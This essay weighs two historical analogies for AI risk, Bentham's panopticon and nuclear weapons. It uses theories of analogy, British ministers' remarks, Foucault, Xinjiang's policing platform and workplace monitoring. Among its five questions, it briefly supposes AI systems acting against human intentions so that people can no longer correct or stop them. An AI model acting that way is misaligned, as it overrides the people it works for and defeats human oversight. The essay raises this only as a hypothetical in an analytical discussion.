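# Historical Analogies for AI Risk: The Panopticon and Nuclear Weapons

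## What a historical analogy does and how to test one

People often explain the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with something familiar, and two of the most common comparisons come from history. One is with the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century so that an unseen inspector could watch any inmate at any time. Writers use it to discuss surveillance, where AI lets a state or a company watch, sort and steer people. The other is with nuclear weapons, which writers use when they are worried about the destruction of cities or of civilisation, or when they are asking how governments might control a dangerous technology. Researchers who study analogy call the familiar thing, here the prison or the bomb, the source, and the thing being explained, here AI, the target.

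Both comparisons have serious defenders. Some critics think both are misleading, and others think they describe parts of the same danger. This dispute is hard to judge without first explaining what an analogy is for, and two remarks by British ministers show why.

### Two ministers of one government

On 10 December 2025 Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, joined the former prime minister Tony Blair on stage at his institute's Christmas party (George Eaton, *Why Tony Blair is watching Shabana Mahmood*, 2025). Mahmood had run the Ministry of Justice until that September. She said her "ultimate vision for that part of the criminal justice system" had been to achieve with AI and technology what Bentham tried to do with his panopticon, namely "that the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". "Similarly", she said, turning to policing, and she mentioned live facial recognition and a wish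 to "get ahead of the criminals". The fullest version of her remarks comes from the Daily Telegraph, as quoted by the blog Naked Capitalism (2026).

The "you" in Mahmood's sentence probably means offenders. The sentence concerns one part of the justice system and describes a past ambition, and as justice secretary she had proposed much wider GPS tagging to create what the Telegraph called "virtual prisons" for people serving sentences in the community. McCaffrey (2026), in *Police chiefs could trial 'Minority Report policing' to identify and catch criminals*, also took her to mean offenders. Scottish Legal News, in *Home secretary dreams of AI-powered 'panopticon'*, wrote that she appeared to extend the idea to society at large, and the consultant Chris Bayliss, writing in UnHerd (2026), added "by extension the general public". This wider reading has some basis, because her word "similarly"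 linked a plan for offenders to a camera technology that scans everyone who walks past.

Mahmood gave her reasons a few weeks later, while defending facial recognition rather than the panopticon remark itself. Nation.Cymru's *Home Secretary defends rollout of live facial recognition to all police forces* (2026) reports her saying that there is "no true liberty if you are unsafe in your own country", that the cameras had already led to 1,700 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police, and that courts would test the evidence as they test fingerprints or DNA. Andy Marsh, who heads the College of Policing, made a related case to the Telegraph, saying police would use predictive tools to pursue the 1,000 most dangerous men who prey on women and girls, so that these men would be the ones who were afraid.

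Politicians and outside groups objected. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of the civil liberties group Liberty, told the House of Lords that she had at first assumed the quotation was fake news. Lord Katz replied for the government that it had no plan for mass surveillance, and that data protection law already limits the police to what is necessary and proportionate. Ruth Ehrlich of Liberty complained that ministers had announced the camera rollout before their own consultation closed, and that police using the technology had wrongly put children on watchlists and exposed black people to a greater risk of misidentification. The Conservative MP David Davis recalled the Post Office scandal, in which, he said, courts had "believed computers rather than people". A Commons motion with five signatures, on the UK Parliament website, objected to "a surveillance framework resembling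 a panopticon". The Scottish think tank Common Weal argued in *Labour, Blair, and the Return of the Panopticon* that the remark was less than a policy but showed how its speaker imagined politics. In November 2026 the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office announcement *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, compared AI to nuclear weapons instead. In *Britain's place in the new world order*, published on 6 July 2026 in the magazine of Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, she argued that countries had reached agreement on nuclear technology only after they saw its power at Hiroshima and asked what would happen if it "fell into the wrong hands". "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima," she wrote. According to The Star's *AI poses biggest security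 challenge of decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026), she said that AI "may become" the greatest security challenge of the next decade, and that Britain, as host of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, was well placed to lead the debate on regulation.

That is a claim about timing, namely that the rules should be agreed on before the disaster. It includes no estimate of how many people AI might kill, and it doesn't imply that AI works like a bomb. Yet MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East opened its report, *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'*, by saying she had warned of a "Hiroshima-level threat to humanity". The Next Web stayed closer to her point in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*, summarizing it as rules before catastrophe.

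### How relations pass from source to target

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse divided such comparisons into three parts, using the example of the theory that treats a gas as a swarm of tiny billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties that balls and molecules are known to share, such as moving and colliding. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as billiard balls being coloured and shiny when molecules are not. The neutral analogy consists of the properties of the source that nobody yet knows whether the target shares. Hesse thought the neutral analogy made a model worth having, because new predictions come from it. If molecules resemble balls in the ways already known, they may also obey the same mechanics in other ways, which a physicist can test.

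Mahmood's comparison divides the same way. A GPS tag and Bentham's tower both let a few officials track many offenders. An offender with a tag lives at home among other people, while Bentham's inmate sits in a cell. The neutral analogy includes whether the offender will behave better because somebody may be watching, and much of the plan's appeal depends on the answer. People who use analogies to persuade tend to present the neutral part as though it were already positive.

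Hesse also required that the source's properties be causally connected in a way that could hold for the target. The psychologist Dedre Gentner based her theory of structure mapping on this kind of connection, setting it out in a 1983 paper of that name. She proposed that someone who understands an analogy drops the attributes of single objects and keeps the relations between objects. When people compare the atom to the solar system, for example, they carry over the idea that the planets go round the sun because it attracts them and is more massive than they are. They don't infer that the nucleus is hot and yellow. Gentner also proposed that people prefer relations that belong to a system, connected by "higher-order" relations such as *causes*, over isolated ones. She called this preference systematicity.

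In the panopticon analogy, the inspector corresponds to the state, the inmate to the offender, and the tower to the tag and software. The building's round shape is not part of the mapping. The relations that matter are that the inspector can see the inmate, the inmate cannot see the inspector, and these two facts together *cause* the inmate to behave. Mahmood's gloss about the eyes of the state included only the first of these relations.

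In Cooper's comparison, the central relation is causal, since the sight of Hiroshima brought about agreement. Treated the same way, the comparison implies that governments will agree about AI only after a disaster. Cooper reasonably wanted them to break that pattern, but the history she cited gives no reason to expect it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), which her own publisher, Chatham House, had released that March, argued that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

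Testing a historical analogy involves checking the facts of the historical case as well as how closely that case matches AI. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, was founded in 1957, twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima, so the shock of the bombing cannot have been enough by itself to create the agency.

### What analogies do for people who have to decide

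The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decisions of 1965 to escalate the war in Vietnam to find out whether politicians reason from historical analogies or only use them to justify what they have already decided. In *Analogies at War* (1992), he concluded that officials had reasoned from history. On his account, an analogy helps decision-makers define the situation, understand what is at stake and find a possible remedy. It also helps them assess whether each remedy would succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

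The Korean War analogy served most of these functions for President Lyndon Johnson's advisers. With Korea in mind, they saw Vietnam as one state's aggression against another, believed the containment of communism was at stake, and favoured sending American troops, who had saved South Korea. The analogy also served as a warning, because China had entered the Korean War when American forces neared its border. Khong uses this to explain why Johnson preferred gradual escalation to the much heavier bombing that some commanders wanted. George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected without success that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion across a border, whereas South Vietnam had a shaky government and faced an insurgency. In Hesse's terms, Ball was listing the negative analogy.

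Khong blamed such failures partly on the ordinary human tendency to pick analogies by surface likeness and then cling to them. In an experiment published in 1981, Thomas Gilovich showed that even irrelevant similarities can influence people's judgement. He gave students an invented crisis in which a large country threatened a small neighbour. Some versions echoed the Second World War, with refugees in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others echoed Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall. Students who read a Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention, though the crisis was the same in substance.

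For AI, the broadest survey of these effects is Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (2023), which reviews 55 analogies used by experts, policymakers and the public. Maas groups them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), how it works (an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave, a successor), what people use it for, or what side effects it has. Nuclear weapons appear under use, as an example of a "critical strategic asset", while catastrophic risk has a separate entry under side effects. Even someone cataloguing analogies neutrally therefore has to decide whether the bomb stands for something states want to own or something that might kill everybody. The review's summary list does not name the panopticon; the nearest entry is "tool of power concentration or control".

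Maas finds that analogies influence what engineers build, what researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame their options, and how legislators and courts treat a technology. In copyright suits over image generators, the choice of analogy comes close to deciding the case. Artists' lawyers called the software a sophisticated collage tool that stores compressed copies of its training pictures. Some critics answered that the models keep no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. On their view, copyright law either does not cover the training or permits it as fair use.

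The measured effects of an analogy can be modest, though. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Law-and-order measures had majority support in both groups, but the majority was smaller among those who read about a virus, who gave more weight to responses modelled on public health. An analogy seems to shift opinion slightly, which matters most where opinion is unsettled, as it is on much of AI policy.

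### Three uses and five questions

A speaker may use a historical analogy to describe how a harm happens, to convey how large it is, or to recommend a remedy. These uses need different evidence. A description of how a harm happens is sound if the causal relations in the historical case also hold for AI. The historical case provides only a standard of comparison for size, so the speaker still has to measure AI against it. A remedy carries over only if whatever made it work in the historical case also exists for AI.

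An analogy can therefore succeed at one use and fail at another. Even if AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war, it might not kill them in a similar way, and inspectors might not be able to count AI models as they count uranium. The panopticon might describe precisely how constant observation changes people's behavior without showing how bad the result would be compared with other dangers.

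Cooper was recommending a remedy, but the report of a "Hiroshima-level threat" turned her recommendation into a claim about the size of the threat. Most writers use the panopticon as a warning, but Mahmood used it as a blueprint for reducing crime. Most of her critics saw it as a harm, and they could accept every part of her analogy and still disagree with her about whether the result was desirable. Ehrlich raised a different kind of objection, misidentification, which has no counterpart in Bentham's prison because an inspector who looks into a cell knows who is inside.

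Maas says that a metaphor cannot really be "wrong", only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for a figure of speech but too lenient when someone bases a forecast or a law on it, because the forecast may be wrong and the law may have bad effects. Five questions help to find where a comparison holds and where it doesn't.

1. What causes the harm? In the prison it is observation, and with the bomb it is an explosion and the decision to set it off. With AI it might be a camera network that works exactly as its designers intended, a criminal with a capable model, or a system that does something nobody asked for.
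2. Who acts? Bentham's inspector and a government with warheads are both human. If AI systems acted against human intentions and people could no longer correct or stop them, a situation that researchers call loss of control, neither source would offer an obvious counterpart.
3. Who suffers? The dispute over Mahmood's "you" was about this. A prison holds a known population; a nuclear war would also kill people in countries that took no part in it.
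4. How fast does the harm come, and can anyone reverse it? A bomb destroys a city in seconds and the dead stay dead. Surveillance grows over years, and a parliament can in principle switch it off, provided that people under surveillance are still free enough to demand it.
5. What remedy does the comparison suggest? Nuclear history brings to mind treaties, inspectors and limits on who may hold the material. The panopticon points towards privacy law, independent watchdogs and a refusal to build the thing at all, unless the speaker admires it, in which case it points towards more cameras.

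## The case for the panopticon: AI as a means of watching and sorting people

Jeremy Bentham took the panopticon from his younger brother Samuel, a naval engineer who managed workshops in the Russian Empire for Prince Grigory Potemkin. In autumn 1786, Samuel designed an "inspection house" in which one person could oversee everybody at work. In *Potemkin and the Panopticon*, Werrett (1999) concludes from the brothers' papers that Samuel meant it chiefly for keeping the supervisors in order, and not, as historians have usually assumed, the unskilled peasants. The supervisors were twenty or so English craftsmen he had hired to train the peasants, who gave him no particular trouble themselves. That September, the man in charge of the craftsmen had sent Samuel a report listing their "laziness, thievery, quarreling, drinking".

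Jeremy was staying on the estate at Krichev, in what is now Belarus. He had read in an English newspaper about plans for a new house of correction, and he saw that the design of his brother's workshop would also suit a prison. He explained the idea in letters dated 1787, which he published in 1791. The workshop was never built, because Potemkin sold the estate in 1787 and Samuel went to fight the Turks.

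### The inspection house

Bentham's *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House* describes a prison with a ring of cells around a central lodge. Each cell has a large window in the outer wall and an iron grating on the inner side, so daylight passes through and anyone in the lodge can see the prisoner's every movement. The walls between the cells extend a few feet past the gratings, which stops the prisoners from seeing one another. Bentham gave the example of a building 100 feet across with 48 cells on each floor, so four floors would hold 192 people.

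Hiding the inspector was harder. Blinds cover the lodge windows, but prisoners could still have seen whether anyone was standing there by the light from the far side, so Bentham divided the lodge into quarters with screens and staggered the openings between them. A thin tin tube runs from each cell to the lodge, partly so that the inspector can speak to one prisoner without the others learning that he is busy.

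Bentham thought an inspector should ideally watch every person at every instant. Since he considered this impossible, he proposed that each person should always have reason to believe he is being watched and have no way to check. He called this the "apparent omnipresence of the inspector" and said his plan combined it with "the extreme facility of his real presence".

In his fifth letter, Bentham argues that the inspector must actually be watching for as much of the time as possible. He expected prisoners to try small offences and then, if nothing happened, larger ones, until they could tell a loose inspection from a strict one. He wanted the inspector's whole family to live in the lodge, since people with nothing else to look at would watch the cells as townspeople watch the street, and would do it for free. Later accounts tend to leave out this need for real watching. Davie, in *The glass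 lantern shattered*, a history of the scheme's defeat, writes that the illusion of permanent surveillance mattered, not the reality. On Bentham's view, a dummy camera would work only until somebody tested it. A design that depends on real watching becomes more effective as watching gets cheaper, and the case for applying it to AI depends heavily on that.

### Who would watch the keepers

From the lodge, a head keeper could also see whether his subordinates were neglecting or abusing the prisoners, and Bentham thought this answered the old question of who guards the guards. A visiting magistrate could inspect the whole of Newgate, London's main gaol, in a quarter of an hour, instead of opening hundreds of cells one by one while the keepers tidied up the rest.

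Bentham went further and proposed to let in the public, including prisoners' friends and idle sightseers, because anyone who looked into the cells would also see how the keeper was running the place. He called these visitors "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". The English translation of Michel Foucault's book on the prison drops the important word, "open", and gives "the great tribunal committee of the world", which the article *Foucault and Bentham* calls nonsensical.

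Bentham spent about twenty years trying to get the prison built. He meant to run it himself as a private contractor and cover its costs with the prisoners' labour. Davie describes penalties that gave the contractor a financial interest in doing the job well, including £50 for each escape and a charge for each prisoner who died. In the 1790s ministers made promises and bought a site at Millbank, beside the Thames, but they never authorised construction.

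A parliamentary committee under George Holford took up the plan in March 1811 and rejected it that May. It objected mainly to the power of the contractor, who would decide nearly everything about the prisoners' treatment and would appoint and dismiss all the staff who might report him. The committee asked Bentham whether such people would complain about the man who employed them. He replied that they could always tell a stranger, who would complain for them. The committee agreed that curiosity would bring plenty of visitors, but it preferred disinterested inspectors with the authority to call the governor to account. Bentham received £23,000 in compensation, according to *Millbank Penitentiary, Westminster, London*, and the government built a penitentiary on his site to another man's design.

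*Samuel Bentham's Panopticon* (Steadman, 2012) reconstructs a school for naval craftsmen that Samuel built in St Petersburg in 1807, with wings radiating from a central inspection room. The inspector sat in a counterweighted chair inside a narrow shaft and could haul himself up or down to surprise a class on any floor. The building burned down in 1818. The only panopticon that Samuel or his brother Jeremy completed was therefore a place of training and work, meant to make people useful.

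### Foucault's three techniques

The French philosopher Foucault made the failed prison famous with *Discipline and Punish* (published in French in 1975). The book is about what he called disciplinary power, which controls people by observing, ranking and correcting them until they regulate themselves. Foucault turns to Bentham's tower late in his argument, after describing the ordinary techniques it brought together. Those techniques resemble present-day AI more closely than the tower does.

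In the chapter *The means of correct training*, Foucault (1977) begins with hierarchical observation. The École Militaire, an officers' training school in Paris, housed pupils in small rooms along a corridor, with an officer's room on each side of every ten pupils. The corridor walls had windows, and the latrines had half-doors so that the supervisor could see a boy's head and legs. Foucault says a single central observer who saw everything would have been perfect, but real institutions needed intermediaries, so they developed hierarchies of monitors, clerks and foremen who were themselves supervised. Factory owners paid for this supervision because a small dishonesty, repeated by hundreds of workers every day, could ruin them.

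The second technique is normalising judgement. A court decides whether somebody broke a law, whereas a disciplinary institution measures how far somebody falls short of a standard, so slowness or a lack of zeal becomes punishable too. Foucault cites a workshop in 1809 where a worker who was absent for more than five minutes without warning lost half a day. He also describes schools run by the Brothers of the Christian Schools, which kept accounts in points. A pupil with a ten-point privilege could use it to cancel a six-point punishment and receive four points in change. The École Militaire divided its pupils into classes marked by their epaulettes, from silver for the very good to brown wool for the bad, and a boy's class determined which punishments he could receive. Foucault argues that the institution is then judging individuals, by their supposed nature and value, rather than their acts.

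Foucault argues that observation and judgement come together in the examination, by which he means hospital rounds and military reviews as well as school tests. France's school for civil engineers held sixteen examinations a year. Each examination left a written record, and with enough records an institution could calculate averages, set norms and compare each person with everyone else. The individual became a "case" whom officials could describe and measure, and might then correct or exclude. For centuries a detailed chronicle of someone's daily life had been a privilege of the powerful, but Foucault points out that disciplinary institutions kept the longest files on patients, children and prisoners.

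In the next chapter, *Panopticism*, Foucault (1995) explains why he regards Bentham's design as a general model. He starts with a seventeenth-century town under quarantine, where an official locks every household in, calls the residents to their windows by name each day, and sends reports up to the magistrates. This surveillance is total, but maintaining it takes an emergency and the threat of death. The panopticon achieves something similar in normal times and without violence. Its power is "visible and unverifiable" because the inmate always sees the tower but never knows whether anyone in it is looking at him. Anyone in the tower, even a servant or a curious visitor, would have the same effect as the governor.

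Foucault then argues that the mechanism does not depend on the building. He calls the panopticon the "diagram of a mechanism of power reduced to its ideal form". Any institution that has to impose a task or a form of behaviour on many people can use it, such as a school, hospital or factory. It lets fewer people watch more people, and it acts before anyone has committed an offence. It also makes the institution better at its ordinary work, which is why institutions adopt it willingly. Foucault argues that by the eighteenth century such mechanisms were spreading beyond the institutions where they began. A French school, for example, might send someone to question a pupil's parents about their catechism and how many beds they had.

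Bentham scholars have criticised Foucault's account of the panopticon. Janet Semple, whom Davie quotes, complained that Foucault turned the panopticon into a symbol and left it unclear that nobody had built the prison. Davie adds that regimes of the kind Foucault describes reached British prisons only decades after Bentham's death, and that the inmates refused to become docile. Bentham had also dropped solitary confinement by 1791 in favour of cells for two or three, which doesn't fit Foucault's picture of the isolated captive. These objections seriously weaken Foucault's book as a history of punishment. They do less to weaken the claim that observation, ranking and record-keeping reinforce one another wherever an institution combines them, which is the claim writers on AI have taken up.

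### What AI changes

Bentham could not have paid for what Davie calls the veritable army of guards needed to watch every prisoner constantly. The police of eighteenth-century Paris faced the same limit outdoors. Foucault lists their 48 commissioners and 20 inspectors, then paid observers, secret agents paid by the day, informers paid by the job, and finally prostitutes. All of these people had to be present and attentive, and had to report what they saw.

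Software removes much of the cost of watching people. London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition, in which a camera measures the faces of passers-by and a program compares them with a watchlist. The force's own report for the year to September 2025 records more than three million faces scanned and 962 arrests. No team of officers could have compared that many strangers with thousands of photographs. The report also records ten false alerts, a tiny share of the total, although eight of the ten people were black. Bentham settled for making the inspector seem omnipresent because actual omnipresence was too expensive. The strongest argument for the panopticon comparison starts from the fact that some kinds of constant watching are now affordable.

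AI also makes it easier to turn records into rankings. An eighteenth-century schoolmaster had to add up the points himself. A program trained on past records can score everyone in a database on their likelihood of reoffending or their expected output at work, and it can update the scores whenever new data arrives. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, examines where the categories come from. One of her examples is a collection of police mugshots that a US standards agency distributed and engineers used to test facial recognition. The people in the photos had been arrested several times and had since died. Neither they nor their families had agreed to this use, and the engineers did not need to know what any of them had done.

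Crawford's best-known case is ImageNet, a set of millions of labelled pictures that did much to start the present boom in AI. Its labels for people included "kleptomaniac" and "loser". In 2019 she and the artist Trevor Paglen put a program trained on those labels online, where visitors could upload a photograph and see which labels they were given. ImageNet's creators then removed more than half of the categories for people. Nobody can see from a face whether someone steals, but Crawford argues that the dataset's format concealed this. People had drawn up the list of human types, and programs were trained on it as if it were a fact about the pictures. Foucault had described the same step at the École Militaire, where a judgement about a boy's conduct became his official class.

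The third part of the argument is about who benefits. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, told a TechCrunch conference in September 2023 that AI is a surveillance technology. She argued that the large technology companies could build modern AI because they already had the data and the computing power, much of both acquired through advertising that tracks people across the internet. She added that the buyers of systems that judge people are usually employers, governments and border agencies rather than the people being judged, and that these judgements affect who gets a job or crosses a border.

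This is too broad as a definition. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't watch anyone, and a chatbot that helps a tenant write to a landlord may shift a little power to the tenant. Her claim is much stronger for systems that identify people or make predictions about them, and there is evidence about the research behind those systems. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and Owens, 2023) examined more than 40,000 documents, made up of three decades of papers in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and the patents that drew on them. The number of papers used in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, and the field's research fed into more than 11,000 such patents. Elite universities and large technology companies contributed heavily. When an institution, country or subfield produced papers that led to patents,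 most of those papers led to surveillance patents.

*Nature* published a revised version of the study in June 2025. The team had also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely, and found that 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data relating to people. Many of the documents obscured this by calling the people in the pictures "objects". The fivefold rise is less striking because computer vision as a whole grew enormously over the same period, and many patented inventions never reach a customer. The close reading is stronger evidence. It suggests that analysing people is a normal aim of the field, which makes it difficult to blame surveillance on a few rogue users of neutral research.

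Whittaker's 2023 essay *Origin Stories* traces the connection back to Charles Babbage, the English mathematician whose designs of the 1820s and 1830s anticipated the computer. Babbage also wrote about how factory owners could divide up work and control workers. Whittaker objects that many histories of computing leave this out, though labour historians discuss it. Bunk's *Plantations, Computers, and Industrial Control*, a summary of the essay, presents her thesis as the claim that Babbage encoded methods of worker control into his engines and that these methods originated in plantation management. The resemblance is real, since slave plantations did set standard tasks and keep detailed records of each worker's output. The thesis is weaker as an explanation of modern AI, because Babbage never finished his calculating engines and a machine's origins don't determine how people use it two centuries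 later. Bentham's panopticon also came out of a workshop, and the essay is more useful as a reminder that managers were dividing work into measurable units, and ranking people by them, long before anyone could automate the job.

### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The fullest public record of a state using data in this way comes from Xinjiang, in north-west China, where from 2017 the government detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The police there used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published by Human Rights Watch in May 2019, reconstructs how the system worked from a copy of the phone app that officials used to send it information and receive instructions. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app. Its code shows which details officials had to enter and which tasks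 the app could give them, but much less about the software on the central servers. The findings describe the system as it stood around 2018.

Officials entered a person's height, blood type and car colour into the platform, along with information about their religious practice and relatives abroad. The platform also received data from checkpoints, cameras (some with facial recognition), and devices that collected the identifying numbers of nearby phones. It tracked vehicles and identity cards, and received records of electricity use and visits to petrol stations.

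The platform could flag people who had committed no crime. According to Human Rights Watch, it looked for departures from what it treated as normal, such as a phone that had gone off the network or a household that used more electricity than expected. It could also send an alert when the person filling a car with petrol was not its registered owner. The app marked 36 types of people for special attention, including those who seldom used their front door, did not socialise with their neighbours, or had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". It also prompted officers to check phones for 51 internet tools that the authorities considered suspicious, including WhatsApp and software for getting round censorship.

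The app then sent an official to investigate. If a household had used a lot of electricity, the official asked for an explanation, chose a reason from a list, and recorded whether police should investigate further. The consequences depended on how threatening the authorities thought the person was. The authorities barred some people from leaving the area where they were registered or from entering public places. They sent others to prison or to what the government called political education camps. Later in 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked police bulletins. According to one, the platform identified 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and detained 706 on criminal grounds. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication, and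 the government described the camps as vocational centres that prevented terrorism.

The system used all three of Foucault's techniques. Officials observed people at home and at checkpoints, the platform compared them with a norm that no law had set out, and each contact added to a file that shaped the next one. Samuel Bentham's original problem arose here too, since the officials doing the watching were also watched. The app scored them on how well they carried out their tasks, and their superiors could see the results. But officials answered only to those superiors. Jeremy Bentham's prison was supposed to admit any stranger who wanted to look, whereas outsiders learned how this system worked because someone got hold of the app.

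It is unclear how much of this depended on AI. Many of the triggers were simple conditions that a programmer could have written decades ago, and the system needed an enormous number of officials to knock on doors and fill in forms. The decision to detain people on such a scale was political, and the government might have carried it out with paper lists. The platform probably added volume. It could give officials thousands of names a week, each with a reason attached, without anyone having suspected those people beforehand. Better AI would reduce the work that still needed people. A current model can read messages and summarise files, which officials might do less thoroughly when they were tired or felt sorry for a neighbour.

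### Consent and accountability

Police forces and employers in democracies use related tools under very different conditions, and this use grew in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the US immigration enforcement agency gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help officials choose whom to arrest and track who had left the country. In Britain, Amnesty International reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that almost three-quarters of police forces had used tools to predict crime. Most of these tools identified places, but eleven forces had used tools that assessed individuals. Amnesty objects that the underlying records reflect earlier policing. If officers have stopped more people in one neighbourhood, the data will show more crime there, and officers will be sent back because of the prediction.

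The panopticon comparison helps distinguish these systems by drawing attention to who keeps a record and who can see it. The Metropolitan Police says it immediately deletes the facial data of anyone who does not match its watchlist. If so, the force observes three million people on camera but builds files on very few of them, and most passers-by never undergo what Foucault called the examination. A prediction tool may place someone in a category for years without using a camera. On Foucault's account, the file deserves at least as much concern as the camera, though many people would find the camera more alarming.

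Consent is weak in both settings. Bentham's prisoners had no choice, and neither do the offenders Mahmood wanted to keep under state surveillance. A pedestrian can avoid a police camera only if she knows it is there and takes another street. An employee can in theory refuse monitoring by resigning. European Union law recognises the problem in one narrow area. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, even with their consent, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act cites the imbalance of power in those settings.

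Most workplace monitoring falls outside that ban. In 2025 the OECD published a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States 90 per cent of firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. These figures include mild uses such as scheduling shifts, but some uses are harsher. Documents that The Verge obtained in 2019 showed that Amazon's system for one Baltimore warehouse measured each worker's pace and time away from tasks, and could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. About 300 people there had lost their jobs over productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said that managers could override the system.

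That reply puts accountability on a manager who may not know how the software reached its result. In the OECD survey, 28 per cent of managers who used such tools were concerned that it was unclear who was responsible when a decision went wrong. To address this, California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, calling it too broad.

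Bentham's remedy was to open the lodge to anyone who cared to look. This is hard to apply to a scoring system, because a visitor to a data centre would learn nothing, while a visitor to his prison could see at once that a prisoner was ill or in irons. Publishing the files for the public to check would expose the people in them a second time. The Holford committee's remedy, an inspector who is independent of the operator and has the authority to act, is easier to apply. It is also closer to the independent watchdog for police facial recognition that the British government promised in November 2026. To do what the committee intended, the watchdog will need access to the watchlists and error records.

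## Whether AI surveillance disciplines people as the panopticon was meant to

Bentham designed his prison to change how people behave. AI surveillance could collect a lot of information about people without disciplining them in this way. A camera network or scoring program might only help the police catch people, or help a company predict what they will buy.

### How much watching it takes

Economists who study crime start by assuming that people obey a rule when the gain from breaking it is less than the penalty multiplied by what they believe is the chance of being caught. Bentham reasoned in much the same way in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), where he wrote that a punishment must grow heavier as it becomes less certain.

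Suppose a prisoner would gain 5 from breaking a rule, the penalty is 100, and a hidden inspector looks at his cell 1% of the time. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so a prisoner who knows these figures will break the rule. Hiding the inspector does not change this. At that rate of inspection, the prisoner will obey the rule only if he believes the chance of being watched is above 5%, more than five times the true rate, or if the governor raises the penalty above 500.

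An overestimate of that size may not last. Suppose the prisoner thinks it equally likely that the inspection is strict and catches 20% of offences, or loose and catches 1%. His estimate is then 10.5%, which makes the expected penalty 10.5, so he obeys the rule. But Bentham expected prisoners to test the inspector with small offences. Each one that goes unpunished makes a loose inspection seem more probable. After seven in a row, the prisoner's estimate falls to about 4.5%, and he now expects to gain by breaking the rule. If the inspection really is loose, he has a 93% chance of getting through all seven tests unpunished.

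If a machine watches all the time and every offence leads to punishment, a penalty of 6 is enough. The authorities can then rely on a small fine or a lost bonus, and a prisoner who tests the system only confirms that it works. This is the best sense in which AI could complete Bentham's design, because the authorities would not need to fool anyone.

Larry Ellison, the co-founder and chairman of the software company Oracle, told financial analysts in September 2024 that under AI surveillance "citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting everything ..." *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he also expected the police to be under constant supervision, as Bentham wanted the panopticon's keepers to be.

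A recorded offence leads to a penalty, however, only if a program detects it and somebody then acts. If cameras record constantly but officials follow up three offences in a hundred, the chance of punishment is 3%, and a penalty of 100 amounts to an expected penalty of only 3. AI has made recording and detecting offences much cheaper than acting on them. Hetzner doubted that constant recording would reform the police, and gave the example of Danny Torres, a Miami-Dade officer. Torres used excessive force while arresting the American football player Tyreek Hill for speeding, even though colleagues' body cameras were filming him. The footage helped to get him suspended.

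Punishing people by mistake also weakens deterrence, because obeying the rule then offers less protection. If the ever-watchful machine also punishes 20% of the people who obey, breaking the rule raises the chance of punishment by only 80 percentage points, from 20% to 100%. With a penalty of 6, the expected penalty rises by 4.8, which is less than the gain of 5 from breaking the rule.

Not everyone makes this calculation. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) cites a 2002 field experiment in which Daniel Nagin and three colleagues varied how closely a company monitored its call-centre staff. A significant fraction behaved as "rational cheaters" and cheated more when they thought the company was checking less, but many others did not respond to the change. The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that monitoring could even reduce effort by spoiling the satisfaction people take in doing a job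 well.

### Protesters in China and readers of Wikipedia

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of AI surveillance across China. It combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government records of who had bought facial-recognition AI, and found that police and other security agencies bought more of it in the quarter after unrest. A simple comparison between places therefore can't show whether AI surveillance deters unrest, because the places with the most AI will often be those with the most unrest.

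The economists got round this by using the weather, which local officials can't control. Some combinations of rain, thunder and visibility make protests more likely, especially on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in the country. The researchers found that this kind of weather led to less unrest in areas where the security agencies already had more AI. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas typically differ) in the agencies' stock of AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects richer or better-run areas. The estimate for AI without cameras is fairly imprecise, and in two of the four versions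 it is statistically significant only at the weakest conventional level.

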